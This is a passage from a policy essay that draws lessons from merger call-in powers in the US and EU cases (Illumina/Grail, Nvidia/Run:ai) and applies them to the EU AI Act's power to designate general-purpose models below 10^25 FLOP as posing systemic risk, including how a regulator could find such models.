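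This case succeeded quickly for a challenge to a completed merger. It helped that Bazaarvoice was a listed company, that it had announced the purchase, and that its customers knew both products. The agencies have the same legal power over unannounced purchases but rarely get to use it, as Wollmann's dialysis study showed.

### Deals the agencies don't hear about

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to hand over information about the acquisitions they had made from 2010 to 2019 without filing. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) counted 616 worth at least $1 million, leaving out patent purchases and deals to hire staff. The companies made between 43 and 79 of them each year, and 65% were worth $25 million or less.

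Of the 616 deals, 94 were above the size-of-transaction threshold. Not reporting them could still have been legal, because a target can fail the size-of-person test or an exemption can apply, for example to a foreign company with few American sales. Deal terms kept few of the others below the threshold. Counting the debts that buyers took on would have put three more deals above it, and counting deferred pay for founders and key employees would have added nine.

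At least 39% of the targets whose age was known were under five years old, and more than half of those with staff figures employed ten or fewer people outside sales. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in its announcement that the companies had made these purchases "largely outside of our purview". The study did not assess how many of the deals harmed competition, and a count of deals doesn't show which targets would have become rivals and which were just useful software. But an authority can learn about such deals very late. The FTC had to use its special power to demand information for research, and it did not publish totals for 2010 until 2021.

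Companies may also deliberately avoid disclosing acquisitions. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) studies a US securities rule that requires listed companies to tell investors about a purchase worth more than 10% of the buyer's assets. If the merger agencies read these disclosures, a company buying a competitor has reason to stay below 10%, while one buying an unrelated business has little reason to do so.

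The data fit this prediction. Among deals that needed no HSR filing, mergers within the same industry became less common just above the 10% line. Mergers across industries did not, and neither did deals reported under the HSR Act, which the agencies already knew about. Barrios and Wollmann found no bunching of deals just below the line, probably because auditors check both the price and the assets. So companies seem to have dropped some purchases of competitors that they would have had to disclose. The effect was about a quarter as large when the researchers used broader industry categories, as one would expect if many companies in a broad category don't compete.

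They also estimated that listed companies made $2.3 trillion of undisclosed acquisitions between 2002 and 2016. The figure covers deals that were not disclosed to investors, so it may include some that the agencies knew about from confidential filings. Most of the rest were presumably harmless. Still, a power to sue over unreported mergers will deter companies more when other rules make those mergers public.

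### Article 22 and Illumina

The European Commission started with less power than the American agencies because it can normally review only mergers that meet the EU's turnover tests. Article 22 of the merger regulation makes an exception by letting member states ask the Commission to examine a merger that does not meet those tests, if it affects trade between them and threatens competition in their territory. Legislators wrote the article in 1989 partly for countries that had no merger law of their own.

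For years the Commission discouraged national authorities from referring deals they had no power to review themselves. It reversed this policy as large companies bought promising firms with hardly any sales, and in March 2021 it published guidance inviting such referrals.

The first test was Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina, the leading maker of DNA sequencing machines, had agreed in September 2020 to pay about $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal met no threshold there. But Grail's competitors depended on Illumina's machines, and the Commission feared that Illumina would cut them off or charge them more. France and five other countries asked the Commission to review the deal.

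| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2021 | The Commission accepts the six referrals |
| 22 July 2021 | It opens an in-depth investigation |
| August 2021 | Illumina completes the purchase without waiting |
| 6 September 2022 | The Commission prohibits the merger |
| 12 October 2023 | It orders Illumina to undo the merger |
| June 2024 | Illumina separates from Grail, keeping 14.5% |
| 3 September 2024 | The Court of Justice rules that the Commission had no jurisdiction |

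The Court held that a national authority can't refer a merger under Article 22 if its own merger law doesn't let it review that merger, though a country with no merger law can still refer one. According to the law firm Weil's *Catch Me If You Can*, the judges stressed that merging companies must be able "easily and quickly to identify to which authority they must turn". Illumina could hardly have done that, because it signed its contract six months before the Commission announced the new policy.

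The Commission then withdrew its decisions in the case, including the prohibition and the order to undo the merger, according to EU Reporter. This was of limited use to Illumina because the companies had already separated, as Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize* notes. The Commission was not solely responsible for the separation, since the FTC had also fought the merger. The ruling also ended the case over Microsoft's deal with Inflection, one of the early reverse acquihires in AI, because seven national authorities withdrew their requests for a review.

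### Call-in powers and Nvidia

On the day of the ruling, Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that the Commission would keep accepting Article 22 referrals from countries with jurisdiction under their own rules. In the statement, quoted in TipRanks' *EU says Court of Justice judgment annuls decision to probe Illumina deal*, she noted that several countries had recently given themselves power over deals below their normal thresholds, so the possibilities for referral were "already more extensive" than at the time of Illumina.

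Eight national authorities had call-in powers by early 2025, including those of Italy, Sweden, Latvia and Slovenia. Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, put the number at nine by June 2026, with another 12 countries expected to follow.

Italy's power to order filings for deals below its thresholds led to the case that will decide whether this approach works. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips among many jobs. Run:ai had negligible revenue, so the deal fell below both the EU and the Italian thresholds. The Italian authority ordered a filing, as its law allows when it sees a concrete risk to competition, and then referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission accepted the referral on 31 October and cleared the deal without conditions on 20 December.

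Nvidia sued anyway three weeks later, because the same could happen to its future purchases. It calls Italy's call-in powers "loosely defined" and argues that a referral based on them breaches the Illumina judgment, and that Italy made the referral too late (summary in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-15/25*, 2025).

Nvidia's argument about legal certainty is strong, but its case differs from Illumina's because Italy had a law that gave it jurisdiction over the deal, and Nvidia could have read that law before signing. Nvidia could also have challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts. Boyce's *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in* (2026) reports that EU judges asked at the March 2026 hearing why it hadn't.

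The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, had not decided the case by mid-June and appears not to have done so by early December. The European Commission noted that the court has rejected a separate challenge by the brewer Brasserie Nationale to an Article 22 referral. That referral came from Luxembourg, which has no general merger control. Article 22 was written for such cases, so that ruling has little bearing on call-in powers.

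If Nvidia wins, national authorities will keep their call-in powers but may be unable to refer a deal to the Commission. Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, told a conference that several countries might then review the same deal at different times. For a company buying a business that operates across Europe, this could be worse than a single review in Brussels.

### Making a call-in power predictable

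A call-in power creates some uncertainty for companies even when authorities don't use it, because the lawyers on every small deal have to consider it. Authorities have rarely used it so far. Gray said that nearly all of the nine countries, apart from Italy, had called in only one merger each.

Gray also argued that the power is good for business because it lets a country raise its ordinary threshold. Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025, and Gray expected higher thresholds from July 2026 to exempt about half of them. If that is right, some 50 pairs of companies a year will no longer have to file, but will face a small risk that the authority calls in their deal. Most would probably accept that exchange.

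Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by setting a deadline. Italy's authority, for example, can call in a deal until six months after it closes. But the event that starts the deadline also has to be clear. Under Article 22, if nobody had to notify a merger, a country has 15 working days to refer it from when it was "made known" to that country. Companies and authorities can disagree about whether a newspaper article or a short email is enough, and Nvidia's complaint about timing shows that courts may have to decide.

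Published criteria also help, especially when they include numbers. The Dutch authority has considered raising its turnover thresholds by a third and adding a call-in power that would apply only if one company had turnover of, say, €30 million, even if the other had none. Two small firms would then know that their merger couldn't be called in, and a large firm buying a start-up would know that its purchase could be. The French authority consulted on a call-in power with both numerical and qualitative criteria, and on the alternative of making companies with significant market power report their deals. The alternative would give companies more certainty and help the authority find the deals, but those companies would have to report many harmless purchases.

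Companies can file voluntarily to settle sooner whether the authority will challenge their merger. In Canada, the competition authority has one year after closing to challenge a merger that the companies notified, and three years if they did not. Voluntary filings also give the authority some of the information it would otherwise have to look for, though the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to file.

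### Designating a model below 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider. The provider of a designated model takes on the same duties as one whose model crossed the threshold.

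| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Their number |
| Training data | Its quality or size, for example in tokens |
| Training compute | FLOP, or indirect signs such as cost, time and energy use |
| Inputs and outputs | Text, images, biological sequences and other types |
| Test results | The range of tasks, the ability to learn new ones, autonomy, access to tools |
| Business reach | Presumed to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
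| End users | The number registered |

Parameters, data and compute do little to identify an efficient model, which is likely to look unremarkable on all three, so test results matter most. The criteria on users could also bring in a popular model that isn't especially capable. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria, and the only figure in the list is 10,000 business users, so a developer cannot work out from Annex XIII whether its model qualifies.

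The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its panel of independent scientists. The panel can send an alert if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. The panel must give the facts and its reasons, and the Commission then decides what to do. This arrangement is useful because outside researchers may notice an unusual model before officials do, and because a written alert is harder to ignore than a conversation.

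A provider can first ask for a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal. It must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the last decision. That should often be possible, because a model that matched the best in January may be well behind them by July. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has to go to court instead.

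Unlike a good merger call-in power, this one has no deadline, so the Commission could designate a model two years after its release. The Act also doesn't give the developer of a smaller model a way to submit its test results and get a binding answer. Adding one would be fairly easy. The Commission might have 60 days to reply, and could reopen the question only if the developer changed the model substantially or had given false information. A permanent guarantee would be unwise, because users sometimes discover abilities that the developer's tests missed.

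### How a regulator would find the model

**Public evaluations** are the cheapest source. Researchers test most of the prominent models within days of release, and anyone can download and test a model whose parameters are public. Anthropic's record-setting models below 10²⁶ FLOP would be easy to spot this way. The AI Office could run a standard set of tests on every new model that did well in public rankings, and look more closely at the few with strong biological or hacking skills. This approach would miss models that a company keeps internal, and a high overall score does not establish that a model is dangerous.

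Developers might also disclose less, as the companies in Barrios and Wollmann's study seem to have done. If a published test score can lead to a designation, a developer close to being designated has a reason to publish fewer scores. It can't easily stop others from testing a model it sells to the public, so withholding is a greater problem for facts that only the developer knows, such as training compute or the results of its own safety tests.

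The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for general-purpose models already classified as posing systemic risk, which leaves out the models a call-in power is meant to reach. If a smaller model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the Commission may learn of it only from the press. It could invite reports from anyone, including hospitals and the companies that build products on the model, without imposing new duties on small developers.

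Whistleblowers may know about a model long before its release, but the EU's protections cover people who report breaches of the law. A developer below the threshold may not have broken any law, so an employee who thinks its model is dangerous can't be sure of protection. California's SB 53 comes closer to what is needed because it protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, but it covers only companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

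Cloud companies can see large training jobs but not what the resulting model can do, and training an efficient model looks like many other jobs. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two days. A regulator that asked about every job of that size would get a long list and need test results to decide which customers to contact.

The best sources therefore depend on the model being public. If a company keeps a model internal, the regulator has to rely on information from employees and perhaps on cloud billing records.

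### What a call-in power does about drift and splitting

Suppose a developer finds a better method and matches the world's best models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It sends no notice, but the model gets the top scores in public tests, and the Commission can still designate it. A call-in power handles this case well, and the legislature doesn't have to guess how fast algorithms will improve.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous hacking ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, and that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Three years later, a start-up could reach the same ability with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Its model would be just as dangerous to a hospital with old software, but would no longer be close to the most advanced models. The Commission would struggle to show that the model's capabilities were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so it might have no power to designate the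 start-up's model. To cover such a model, the law would need a test based on particular abilities, such as breaking into well-defended systems, instead of a comparison with the best current models.

Under the Act, the power also covers only general-purpose models. A specialised tool for designing proteins would probably fall outside it, however dangerous the tool was, although Annex XIII mentions biological sequences.

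As training runs grow, a call-in power might let the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Ireland raised its merger thresholds. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 84 models would lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Without notices from their developers, the Commission would have to find the worrying ones by itself. A call-in power makes it safer to exempt these models from the expensive duties, but the Commission would still want the short notice, which would save it much of that search. Ireland's higher thresholds saved companies more work than dropping this notice would, because a merger filing is much longer than a two-line notice.

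Splitting a training run matters less under a call-in power, because the Commission can look at the finished model without asking how its developers divided the training or why they did so, which is hard to prove. Bunching just below the threshold also becomes less attractive, since a developer that trims its run to 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP can no longer be sure of escaping the rules.

But the Commission still has to find someone responsible. In the earlier example, company B did only the reinforcement learning on company A's model, and neither company had to send a notice. The Commission could still treat B as the provider, because the one-third line is only indicative. B might then challenge the decision with much the same argument about predictability that Illumina made.

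The Commission will usually designate a company after training has ended, which is too late if somebody has already stolen or downloaded the model's parameters.
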